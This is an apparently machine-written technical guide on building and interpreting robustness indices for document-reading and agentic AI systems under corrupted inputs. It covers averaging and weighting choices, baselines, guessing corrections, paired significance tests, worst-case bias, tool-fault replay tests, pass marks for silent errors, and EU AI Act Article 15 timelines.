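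### Geometric, arithmetic or harmonic

The cube root of the product of three numbers is their geometric mean. A low score reduces the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean, so a high score on one measure compensates less for a low score on another. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), which tests whether models can restore scrambled phrases, combines two robustness scores with a harmonic mean, which a low score reduces even more. For scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the arithmetic mean is 0.60, the geometric mean 0.52 and the harmonic mean 0.45.

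Recalculating the OCR-Robust ranking with an arithmetic mean of the same three numbers shows how much the averaging method affects the ranking. The table gives each system's place among the 18.

| Ranked by | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 with GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 4 | 1 | 18 |
| Average retention | 2 | 12 (tied) | 1 |
| Worst-case retention | 2 | 15 | 3 |
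| CRI | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 4 | 14 |

The top seven places are the same with either mean, but the pipeline rises from 18th to 14th with the arithmetic mean, passing four models that each answer nearly twice as many clean questions correctly. Its high retention makes up for its poor accuracy, which Cheng and colleagues chose the geometric mean to prevent. The geometric mean is better when a system must be at least adequate in every respect, though setting a minimum for each number enforces this more explicitly.

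### Weights

The mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, so snow counts as much as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich's own definition of corruption robustness, however, weights each corruption by how often it occurs. Equal weighting is a convenient choice when nobody knows the frequencies.

For the new invoice system, average retention is 0.91 with typos, 0.75 with blur and 0.94 with missing fields. These scores have an equal-weight average of 0.87. Suppose the company's records show that 60% of damaged invoices have missing fields, 30% have typos and 10% are blurred. Weighting by these shares raises the average to 0.91. A tester without such records could use a mix taken from bug reports, like the one in MCP-Injector, if the reports cover systems similar to the tester's own.

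Equal weights can also give some kinds of error more influence than others. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested image-reading models on 49 types of image damage. Forty-two types have three levels of severity and seven, such as flipping the image or inverting its colours, are either on or off, which makes 133 conditions. The paper's mCE averages over types, so the on-off changes get 14% of the weight. Its other main index averages over conditions, so they get 5%. Ten of the 49 types alter colour or tone and only three cover part of the image, so a model that copes well with odd colours has an advantage in both indices.

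Some indices weight different kinds of measurement as well as different corruptions. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) averages five measures, each with a weight of 0.2 by default. Users can give each measure a preference score $p$ instead, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{p_i}}{\sum_j e^{p_j}}.$$

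A preference of 1 for one measure and 0 for the other four gives the first a weight of about 0.40 and the others about 0.15 each. Few users would guess that one step of preference nearly triples a measure's relative weight, so it is better to publish the weights than the preferences.

*BRUCE* adds three terms to the loss of accuracy: the change in how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the loss of variety in its answers, and a weighted count of answers that turned from right to wrong. The four terms have equal weights, on the grounds that no theory ranks one above another. Other weightings gave scores that correlated with the originals at about 0.95 to 0.99. This suggests that the general pattern doesn't depend much on the weights, but two models with close scores can still swap ranks.

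Confidence figures aren't available for some models, so *BRUCE* averages only the other three terms for them. This leaves a model's index unchanged only if the missing term would have equalled the average of the others, although the paper describes it as neither a penalty nor an advantage. Suppose a model scores 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25 on the first three terms and 0.05 on confidence. Its index is 0.20 with all four terms and 0.25 without confidence. Since lower is better, the model would look less robust only because its developer doesn't disclose the confidence figures. Comparing all the models on the three terms they share would be fairer.

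A tester can check how much the weights affect the results by leaving out one component at a time and by trying many sets of random weights. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) did both for a score that combines four signs of faulty reasoning. The order of the results never changed, but decisions based on a threshold were much less stable, with a stability between 0.25 and 1 when a component was left out. An index can therefore be suitable for ranking systems but not for deciding which ones pass.

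### The baseline as a hidden weight

Dividing by a baseline's errors also gives more weight to corruptions that the baseline handles well, because their denominators are smaller. In this invented example, X and Y are competing systems, and P and Q are two possible baselines.

| | Errors with typos | Errors with blur | mCE with baseline P | mCE with baseline Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 10% | 40% | 65 | 50 |
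| System Y | 20% | 25% | 75 | 45 |
| Baseline P | 20% | 50% | 100 | |
| Baseline Q | 50% | 50% | | 100 |

The choice of baseline can change the ranking. X beats Y with baseline P, which handles typos fairly well, but loses to Y with baseline Q. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do", even one that gets everything wrong, which turns the mCE into a plain average. They are right that any baseline puts the scores on a common scale.

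The relative mCE is more fragile. If the old invoice system had lost only 1 point in total to missing fields instead of 18, the new system's ratio for that corruption would be 12 instead of 0.67. Its relative mCE would rise from 0.80 to 4.6, even though the new system had not changed. A baseline that loses very few points to one type of corruption is therefore a poor choice for this index.

### Severity levels that don't match difficulty

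Averaging over light, medium and heavy damage assumes that the levels mean roughly the same thing for every corruption. In Saxena and colleagues' test on everyday images, light "glass blur", which mimics a view through textured glass, lowered nine models' scores by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. Glass blur also did the most harm at the light level and the least at the heavy one. Testers who get such a result should look at the damaged images before drawing conclusions about the models, because the program that damages the images may be setting the levels incorrectly.

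Corruptions matched by appearance can still reduce a model's accuracy by very different amounts. In a pilot test with 18 corruptions, Cheng and colleagues adjusted each one until it changed the image by the same amount according to LPIPS, a measure designed to approximate how different two images look to people. The average relative loss of accuracy ranged from 2% with frost to 46% with pixelation. An average over "heavy" damage is therefore hard to interpret unless the settings are published with it.

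### Capping and random variation

Without a cap on retention, a gain under one corruption can cancel a loss under another. A cap prevents this but lowers the average whenever scores vary by chance. Suppose two corruptions are harmless, and a system with a clean accuracy of 80% scores 82% with one and 78% with the other. Its average retention is 1.00 without the cap and 0.99 with it. The difference is larger when a test has few items per condition.

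Published results don't always make clear whether the capped or uncapped version was used. Cheng and colleagues' formula has a cap, but their confidence interval for Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking's average retention on documents reaches 1.027, which is higher than a capped average can be. They may have left out the cap when they calculated the intervals. Publishing both versions is easy, and a large gap between them is a sign that some scores rose when the data was damaged.

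### Correcting for guesses

Part of any multiple-choice score comes from guessing, as in the typo test of logical inference. The correction subtracts $g$, the score the system gets without using the material at all:

$$R'=\frac{A_{c,s}-g}{A_{\text{clean}}-g}.$$

For two systems that answer questions with four options, $g$ is 25%. If one system's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and the other's falls from 40% to 30%, both have a retention of 0.75. The correction lowers retention to 0.64 for the stronger system and 0.33 for the weaker one.

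The guessing rate can be too low a value for $g$, because a model may be able to answer some questions from the text alone. Saxena and colleagues ran every model without the images. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with ten options, Qwen3-VL-4B still scored about 24%, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. They therefore express each loss as a share of the points a model gains from seeing the image. This share equals $1-R'$. The table compares this index, averaged over all 133 conditions, with the mCE for three of the nine models.

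| | InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 42.0% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy without images | 26.9% | 23.7% | 24.4% |
| mCE (place) | 85.0 (1st) | 89.0 (2nd) | 98.9 (6th) |
| Average share of image benefit lost (place) | 5.2% (5th) | 12.1% (7th) | −6.8% (1st) |
| Average points lost | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

On the corrected index, Qwen3-VL-30B drops from second place to seventh, and the small model from the same family rises from sixth to first. The small model's negative loss means it did slightly better on damaged images than on clean ones. It gained only 7.1 points from seeing the images at all, so an average change of half a point, or two or three of the 532 questions, becomes almost 7% of that gain. Neither index is wrong, but they measure different things. The large model does well on the mCE because it is more accurate, while the small one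 does well on the corrected index because it hardly uses the images.

Small denominators can also exaggerate ordinary results. Under two kinds of heavy damage, Qwen3-VL-4B lost more than 100% of the benefit of the images, and Saxena and colleagues call these corruptions "truly adversarial". Its largest drop was 7.4 points, about 0.3 points more than the images had added, a difference of one or two questions. When a system gains little from the material, the loss in points is more trustworthy than any ratio.

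### Choosing which corruptions to include

An index depends on which corruptions it includes. Cheng and colleagues chose their corruptions from the 18 candidates in the pilot test, which used six models and 100 questions. For each candidate, they calculated three measures from the retention $r_{m,s}$ of model $m$ at severity $s$.

The mean relative drop is the average loss over $M$ models and $S$ severities:

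$$\text{MRD}=\frac{1}{MS}\sum_{m,s}(1-r_{m,s}).$$

Separability is the average gap in retention between two models:

$$\text{SEP}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|r_{i,s}-r_{j,s}\right|.$$

Monotonicity is the share of steps from one severity to the next in which retention does not rise:

$$\text{MON}=1-\frac{\text{number of rises}}{M(S-1)}.$$

If a corruption lowers one model's retention to 0.9 and another's to 0.5, the mean relative drop is 0.30 and the separability is 0.40. If it lowers both to 0.7, the mean drop is still 0.30 but the separability is zero, so the corruption does not help rank the two models. The table shows some of the pilot results.

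| Corruption | Mean relative drop | Separability | Monotonicity | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 0.461 | 0.295 | 0.722 | No |
| Glass blur | 0.445 | 0.258 | 0.667 | Yes |
| Elastic distortion | 0.310 | 0.211 | 0.889 | Yes |
| Motion blur | 0.292 | 0.313 | 0.611 | Yes |
| Colour shift | 0.230 | 0.112 | 0.833 | Yes |
| Snow | 0.217 | 0.211 | 0.778 | Yes |
| Slight rotation | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.611 | No |
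| Contrast | 0.044 | 0.111 | 0.556 | No |
| Frost | 0.020 | 0.174 | 0.722 | No |

Cheng and colleagues excluded pixelation because it made letters unrecognisable and so destroyed the answers. They then chose corruptions one at a time from the rest, balancing the three measures and avoiding near-duplicates.

The measures are too noisy to justify three decimal places. With six models and four severities, monotonicity is based on only 18 steps, and shuffling the severities would give a score of about 0.5. Motion blur's 0.611 means that retention rose in 7 of the 18 steps. Frost's separability is also suspicious. Frost lowered retention by only 2% on average, yet the models differed by 17 points, which is possible only if some of them did better with frost than without it. With 100 questions, much of that difference is probably due to chance, which separability does not separate from real differences.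 When Cheng and colleagues repeated the selection with 1,000 random resamples of the questions, elastic distortion was chosen in 98% of them but colour shift in only 44%.

A more basic limit is that the corruptions that best separate models may not be the ones that occur in use. The list includes snow, which does not occur in scanned office documents, but leaves out five milder corruptions that often affect photographs of documents or screens: slight rotation, glare, brightness changes, low contrast and moiré (a ripple pattern). In the pilot, the mean relative drop is 30% over the five chosen corruptions and 8% over the five milder ones. The same six models on the same questions would therefore have an average retention of about 0.70 on the first list and 0.92 on the second.

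Cheng and colleagues say they don't aim to simulate real-world damage, and their list suits a benchmark meant to tell models apart. A company choosing a system for its own invoices should start from a sample of its own damaged documents. Even if all the candidates handle most of the damage equally well, the company would learn that it has little reason to pay more for one of them to handle that damage.

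### What to publish beside the index

The full table of accuracies should always accompany an index, because readers can then apply their own weights or another formula. If the index uses a baseline, they also need the baseline's table. Saxena and colleagues suggest several figures that show what an average hides, including the share of conditions in which a system loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy and the largest drop at the lightest severity. For the new invoice system, a useful summary would look like this:

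| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% |
| CRI, with equal weights and retention capped at 1 | 0.70 |
| Average retention | 0.87 capped, 0.87 uncapped |
| Worst condition | Heavy blur, with an accuracy of 40% and a retention of 0.50 |
| Conditions with a loss of more than a tenth | 4 of 9 |
| Largest drop with light damage | 4 points, with blur |

The summary should name the worst condition as well as give its score. A failure under heavy blur matters to a company whose drivers photograph delivery notes in the rain, but not to one that receives every invoice as a digital file. The summary should also give the number of items per condition, the exact severity settings and, for multiple-choice questions, the system's score when it answers without the material.

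Like plain accuracy, these formulas don't distinguish flagged results from silently wrong ones, so the tester should also publish the silent error rate for every condition.

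## Checking that the result is sound and setting a pass mark

A tester can calculate an index from any table of scores, even one distorted by a bug in the test software. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports such a bug in an earlier version of the same study. The software inserted false statements into a chosen number of three retrieved passages, and a small Llama model answered questions from them. A rounding rule changed at least one passage even when the setting was zero, so the published "clean" baseline included altered passages. Fasolino studied deliberate tampering, but the same bug could spoil a test of accidental damage.

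### Five checks before trusting a score

**The corruption was applied.** The software should log every change it makes, because it can't always make the changes it is told to make. When Fasolino's corrected software was told to alter all three passages, the rule for swapping numbers altered all three in only 6% of cases, because most passages had no number it could swap. The rule for swapping names did so in 29% of cases and the rule for inserting a negation in 37%. Fasolino had previously ranked the three rules by the harm they did, but withdrew the ranking because the rules had applied different amounts of corruption.

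The tester should save the exact text the model received to confirm that it included the damaged material, since a search step may fetch a different document or an agent may never call the broken tool. Even then, the model may not need the damaged material to answer, as in some of the reasoning tests. To check for this, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) compares a model's score when it is given a chain of reasoning with its score from the question alone.

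Someone who hasn't seen the clean versions should try to answer a sample of the damaged items, to check that the correct answer can still be worked out. The tester can then separately score the items that can no longer be answered.

**The test apparatus alone changes nothing.** The tester runs the whole procedure with the damage set to zero. In Fasolino's corrected version, the two prompts were identical in all 147 such pairs. The answers matched word for word in only 88.4% of them, but one answer went from right to wrong and none went the other way. In the faulty version, 14 answers had gone from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. Random variation should push answers in both directions about equally, so the lopsided result pointed to a bug. Damage that is certain to hurt, such as a blank page in place of the invoice, is also worth including, because if the score doesn't fall, the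 test can't detect harm.

**A sound result needs a scorer that grades damaged outputs fairly.** Fasolino's first scorer looked for a keyword, so it accepted "Madrid, not Paris" when the right answer was Paris. Ungraded runs can also distort a comparison. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), a Claude Haiku model solved all 28 graded problems with clean tool results and 21 of 29 with corrupted ones, a drop of 27.6 percentage points. Three more clean runs had no grade because they ended without an answer in the required form. Counting them as failures would lower the clean score to 90% and the drop to about 18 points.

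Judge models need testing on damaged runs that the agent handled well. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge model a description of the injected fault and asked whether the agent had relied on the false information. The judge wrongly answered yes in 16 of 20 damaged runs where the agent hadn't, compared with 5 of 32 clean runs. It often seems to have mistaken the presence of a fault for a mistake by the agent.

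### Did the agent see the evidence?

A test can pass all five checks and still not support the conclusion drawn from it. For example, if an agent repeats a false value from a tool, a tester can conclude that it ignored contrary evidence only if the agent saw that evidence before using the value.

SSCBench measures how often this happens, using simulated retail and airline tasks, four types of fault and five models. In one type, the agent tries to change a flight reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation before telling the customer that the flight has changed. The table covers 141 runs with this fault. Its row totals are calculated from the published percentages.

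| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false success message |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the message | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| After using it | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |
| All runs | 141 | 101 (72%) |

The 72% figure measures how often the false message spread. Only 17 of the 101 failures involved an agent that relied on the message despite having seen evidence against it. In the other 84, the agent hadn't checked in time. Those failures need a different fix, such as making the software look up the reservation after every change.

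DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the evidence in its 30 runs and relied on the false message every time, while GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the message once. He and colleagues caution that this comparison does not prove that seeing the evidence prevented the mistakes, since more careful agents may both check more and make fewer errors.

Small details of the test also affect the results. When the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation again, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and the number that relied on the false message rose from 76 to all 115. Even with the same case and model, repeated runs fell in different rows of the table in 11 of 89 groups. The tester therefore has to check each run's log for what the agent saw and when.

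The agent's final position alone is a misleading measure of recovery. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer endorsed the false message at the end but had already acted on it. In 14 of the 17 failures where the evidence came early, the agent still endorsed the message at the end.

### Changing one tool reply

Agents can take different paths on different runs, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in the result. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reduces this problem by recording a clean run and replaying it with one change.

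During the clean run, AgentCheck saves every tool reply with the tool's name, arguments and call number. It then runs the agent again on the same task and answers matching calls with the saved replies, except for one reply that it damages. In the invoice system, the order lookup would return the same reply as before, while the supplier lookup would return an old bank account. Any difference in the tool data up to that point would come from the injected fault.

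The test becomes less controlled once the agent reacts to the fault, because it may make a call that has no saved reply. AgentCheck sends such calls to the live tool, whose data may have changed since the clean run. A live call can also have real consequences, so Mazumder and Lia recommend using read-only tools or an isolated test environment.

### The paired test

Suppose a system answers 80% of 400 items correctly in the clean run and 76% in the corrupted run. If the tester treats the runs as independent, as though each used different items, the drop divided by its standard error is

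$$z=\frac{0.80-0.76}{\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{400}+\frac{0.76\times0.24}{400}}}=1.37.$$

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the drop. By convention, a difference is significant when $z$ is above 1.96, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the damage had no effect in either direction. This drop isn't significant. But the two runs used the same items, so the tester can compare them one by one:

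| | Right when damaged | Wrong when damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 296 | 24 |
| Wrong when clean | 8 | 72 |

The damage broke 24 items, and 8 others recovered. The other 368 had the same result in both runs, so they give no sign of whether damage helps or hurts. If it made no difference, the 32 changes should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

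$$z=\frac{24-8}{\sqrt{24+8}}=2.83.$$

The drop is now clearly significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.7 points, compared with −1.7 to 9.7 when the runs are treated as independent. Pairing doesn't guarantee significance, however. If 60 items had broken and 44 had recovered, the drop would still be 4 points, but $z$ would be only 1.6.

Pairing also reduces the number of items needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula

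$$N^*=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the drop to detect and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the item-by-item differences. This many items give an 80% chance of finding a real drop of that size. With the numbers in the table, the answer is about 385 items, compared with about 1,680 for independent runs. In 40 comparisons between different models, Kotawala found that the independent formula asked for a median of 2.15 times as many items.

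Testers should use the exact version of McNemar's test, which calculates the p-value from coin-toss probabilities, when there are few changed items or the result is close to the threshold. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, the approximate test gave a significant p-value of 0.049, but the exact test gave 0.054. For the 24 and 8 items above, the exact p-value is 0.007.

Both versions assume that the items are independent. Five misspelled versions of each of 80 questions are not 400 independent items, because a model that finds a question hard will probably fail several versions of it. Fasolino had 49 questions, only 37 of them different, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling those 37. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases, and cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations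 are 40 to 60% too small.

To show that a system tolerates the damage, the tester has to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. A non-significant result isn't enough. The system above lost 4 points, but that result wouldn't establish that its loss is under 5 points, because the interval extends to 6.7.

### Why worst-case scores come out too low

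Testing many conditions and reporting the lowest score makes a system look worse than it is. Suppose a test has 330 items in each of 15 conditions, the size of Cheng and colleagues' test on charts, tables and diagrams. Suppose also that the damage is harmless, so the system's true accuracy is 70% in every condition. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{330}}=0.025,$$

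or 2.5 points. If the 15 scores are independent, the lowest will be about 1.74 standard errors below the true value on average. The expected minimum is therefore 65.6%, more than 4 points too low, and the system has a worst-case retention of about 0.94 even though it lost nothing.

*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) covers the opposite case, the bias from reporting the best of several scores. Its figures for normally distributed noise imply an average error of 1.54 standard errors with 10 scores and 1.87 with 20.

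Using the same items in every condition reduces the bias. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, the clean score and the other 15 scores all fall together, so only random variation that differs between conditions contributes to the bias. If the correlation between scores is 0.8, the expected bias in the example falls from 4.4 points to about 2.

Viakhirev and colleagues compared two ways of using 64 test questions to choose the best of eight configurations of one language model. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was 3.09 points too high on average. When each answered its own 8 questions, the winner's score was 18.87 points too high. Part of this gap comes from the smaller sets, since a score from 8 questions is about 2.8 times as noisy as one from 64.

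The bias matters most when there are many conditions and the losses are small. Saxena and colleagues report the largest drop over 133 conditions. They tested Qwen3-VL-4B on 532 questions, and its accuracy was 31.5%. With those numbers, chance alone would produce a largest drop of about 5 points if the conditions were independent. The model's actual largest drop was 7.4 points. The conditions share images, which makes the bias smaller than 5 points, but some of the 7.4-point drop is probably due to chance. By contrast, Yang and colleagues used the same 700 questions in all 15 conditions, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 99.9% with clean documents to 50.4% with factual errors, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

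The lowest score across conditions tends to be below the true minimum. To correct for this bias, a tester can use half the items to find the worst condition and the other half to measure it. The new score tends to be slightly too high, because the selected condition may not be the true worst. Since the two scores err in opposite directions, together they give a rough idea of the true minimum.

### Seeds and repeated runs

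*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of random error. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and data noise arises because another set of questions would give a different score. Rerunning a test on the same questions reveals only prediction noise.

Fixing the seed for the model's random choices makes a run easier to reproduce, but Wang calls this a brittle way to reduce noise. In a corruption test, the clean and damaged prompts differ, so the same seed won't produce matching choices in the two runs. Averaging several runs is more reliable, and it works especially well with pairing. Wang gives the difference needed for significance between two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

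| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Independent | 11 points |
| Independent, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In the 400-item example, the standard error of the paired drop is 1.4 points. If three quarters of the variance came from prediction noise, five runs of each version would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 0.7. Five runs on 400 items still provide only 400 independent items, so the tester should average the results for each item before comparing the versions.

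The damage should have its own random seeds, and the tester should use several to create different damaged versions, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the typos hit important words or harmless ones. Fasolino used three independent sets of changes. The tester should also save each damaged version so that others can repeat the test.

### Retesting after a repair

After repairing a system, the tester should first rerun it on the same damaged items with the same files and settings. AgentCheck does this by repeating the fault with the repair switched on. If every check that had failed now passes, it marks the fix as confirmed. Mazumder and Lia warn that this confirmation applies only to that fault in that scenario and does not certify general robustness.

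Rerunning only the failures makes a repair look better than it is. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 24 failed items correctly, about 12 will pass on the second attempt without any repair. The tester should rerun all the items, or run the old system again alongside the new one, and use the paired test to compare the two systems.

The next step is to test the repair on corruption types it was not designed for. The table shows how many of ten scenarios a Llama 3.3 70B agent passed for each fault in AgentCheck. The last column shows the results when retries are combined with a check on the structure of replies and a filter for malicious instructions.

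| Fault | No repair | Retries | All repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Out-of-date value | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Empty reply with no error | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Retries fixed the explicit errors but barely helped with silent ones. They even fixed refused permissions, presumably because each fault affected only one call, whereas a real lack of permission would also block the retry. The combined repairs did worse on timeouts than retries alone.

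Many of these differences could be chance. The same agent without repairs passed 8 of 10 server-error scenarios in the paper's main results but only 5 in this comparison. That count also rose from 5 to 10 with the filter for malicious instructions, which should not affect server errors. Mazumder and Lia report identical outcomes when they repeated 36 scenarios, but the two different results without repairs show that results for the full set can vary.

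The repaired system also needs a new run on clean inputs, to check that the repair hasn't harmed how it handles ordinary inputs. It also needs testing on fresh items with the original type of damage, to check that the repair works beyond the examples the developer used to design it.

### Setting a pass mark

A pass mark should come from the harm that silent errors would do in use, and the tester should set it before seeing the results. Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices a month and a manual review finds that 2% are damaged. A wrong payment costs €200, and the company will accept a loss of €1,000 a month from damaged invoices. The highest acceptable silent error rate on those invoices is

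$$s_{\max}=\frac{\text{acceptable loss}}{\text{damaged items}\times\text{cost per error}}=\frac{1000}{200\times200}=2.5\%.$$

If 5% of invoices were damaged, the limit would be 1%. The damage rate should come from a random sample checked by people, because a system's error logs leave out damage it didn't detect.

The tester should weight the silent error rate by the company's mix of damage, as with average retention. If 60% of the damage is missing fields, 30% is typos and 10% is blur, silent error rates of 1%, 2% and 12% respectively average to 2.4%, just under the limit. The company may still want a separate limit for blur, especially if one supplier sends only photographs. It also needs a limit on how many invoices the system flags for review. An index such as the CRI can't replace these limits because it doesn't translate into a cost.

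A measured rate below 2.5% isn't enough to pass, because the true rate may be higher. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2.5%, a system needs at least 119 damaged invoices with no silent errors, or 188 with one. Three errors in 300 invoices, a measured rate of 1%, would narrowly fail this test. A scorer that overlooks a fifth of silent errors also lowers the measured rate, so a system with a true rate of 3% will appear to have a rate of 2.4%.

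### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its surroundings, but the Act sets no numerical pass mark, such as a minimum retention. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must state in the system's instructions how accurate it is and which measures of accuracy they used. The article also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't prescribe a corruption test. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

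The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) give the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, and their AI safety components | 2 August 2028 |

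A system that only pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk, but one that assesses people's creditworthiness is listed as high-risk. The rule generally covers systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

Legal 500 attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that companies can follow to show compliance. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Companies with high-risk systems should check for a published standard on robustness before fixing their test methods. They still need to justify a pass mark for their own use.

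## Finding the weak stage in a pipeline of OCR and a language model

When a pipeline that joins OCR to a language model gives a wrong answer, the answer alone doesn't show which stage caused it. Suppose a smudge covers part of the first digit of an invoice total of €1,250, so that it could be a 1 or a 7. The OCR software has to output something, and it outputs 7,250, with no sign that the 7 was a guess. A person looking at the scan would have noticed the smudge, but the language model receives only the text and may report the number as confidently as one from a perfect scan.

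Cheng and colleagues argue that reading damaged text differs from recognising damaged objects because the damage produces discrete wrong symbols, which later reasoning amplifies. Some OCR software gives a confidence score for each character, but a pipeline that passes on only plain text loses those scores.

### Character error rate

The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate (CER). It counts the single-character changes that would turn the OCR text into the correct text, and divides them by the length of the correct text:

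$$\text{CER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N},$$

where $S$ is the number of wrong characters, $D$ the number missing, $I$ the number of extra ones, and $N$ the number of characters in the correct text. If the software reads 1,250 as 7,2500, it has one wrong character and one extra one, so the CER is 2/5, or 40%.

A CER of 2% sounds low, but a single wrong character spoils an invoice number. If errors are independent, a ten-character number survives intact with a probability of

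$$0.98^{10}=0.82,$$

so almost one in five would be wrong. A 22-character bank account number would survive only 64% of the time.

Real OCR errors cluster, because a fold, a faint patch or an unusual font affects many characters at once. So a given character error rate (CER) leaves more fields intact than it would if errors were independent. In the extreme case, a CER of 2% could mean that one invoice number in 50 is completely wrong and the other 49 are correct. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean CER of 9.9% for its English texts, most of them from old newspapers. Independent errors at that rate would damage about 41% of five-letter words, but the measured word error rate was 26%. Testers who need to know how many fields are correct should therefore count them rather than estimate the number from the CER.

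CER also weights every character equally, although a wrong digit in a total matters more than a wrong letter in a greeting. Some scoring programs ignore certain characters. In *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) replaced punctuation with spaces before scoring. That suits people searching an archive, but it turns both 1,250.00 and 1.250,00 into "1 250 00" and removes the minus sign from a credit note.

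### Replacing one stage at a time

To find the weak stage, a tester can replace each stage's output with a perfect version and see how much the final result improves. In this invented example, the invoice system processes the same 200 scans three times.

| What the tester supplies | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Only the scans | 70% |
| Perfect text in place of the OCR output | 84% |
| A perfect record in place of the extracted one | 92% |

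Replacing the OCR output with perfect text raises the score by 14 points, so better OCR software could add at most that much. Replacing the extraction program's output with a perfect record adds another 8 points, which had been lost to that program's own mistakes. The last 8 points are lost to the language model's errors, since the perfect record gave it everything it needed, and a better model might recover up to 8.

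The tester then adds errors to the perfect version. Suppose the share of correct decisions falls from 84% to 82% when 1% of the characters are wrong, and to 71% when 3% are. A modest improvement in OCR, from 3% wrong characters to 1%, would then recover most of the loss, and paying for near-perfect text would add little. The tester can also put an error in the record, for example by changing a total, to see whether the language model catches it when comparing the record with the order.

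The calculation is harder when two stages use the same text. In a RAG system, both the search step and the language model use the OCR text. The tester can give perfect text to either step, to both or to neither. These figures are also invented.

| | Model reads perfect text | Model reads OCR text |
|---|---|---|
| Search uses perfect text | 80% | 72% |
| Search uses OCR text | 70% | 66% |

OCR errors lower the score by 14 points in total. Damaging only the search text lowers it by 10 points, and damaging only the text the model reads lowers it by 8. These drops add up to more than 14 because some questions fail when either text is damaged. A fair way to divide the 14 points is to average the drop from damaging each text first and damaging it second. For the search text, the drop is 10 points if it is damaged first and 6 if second, an average of 8. For the model's text, the drop is 8 or 4,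 an average of 6.

A model that reads images directly has no OCR output to replace, but the tester can supply the correct text alongside the image. *Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adding the text raised average scores and reduced the differences between languages, with larger effects on smaller models. If the correct text helps, the model was having trouble with reading the image rather than with answering the question.

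### OHRBench

The OHRBench benchmark applies this method to RAG. For Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, annotators corrected the text of 8,561 pages from textbooks, newspapers, contracts, financial reports and similar documents. GPT-4o wrote questions from the corrected text, and 8,498 of them passed the checks. The benchmark has three tests:

- **Retrieval** measures how much of the evidence for an answer appears in the two passages that the search step ranks highest.
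- **Generation** gives the language model the page that the question came from, so search can't fail.
- **The overall test** runs the search and then has the model answer from what it finds.

The last two tests use an F1 score, which here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The table shows averages over two search methods and two small language models. Edit distance is closely related to CER, and lower values are better.

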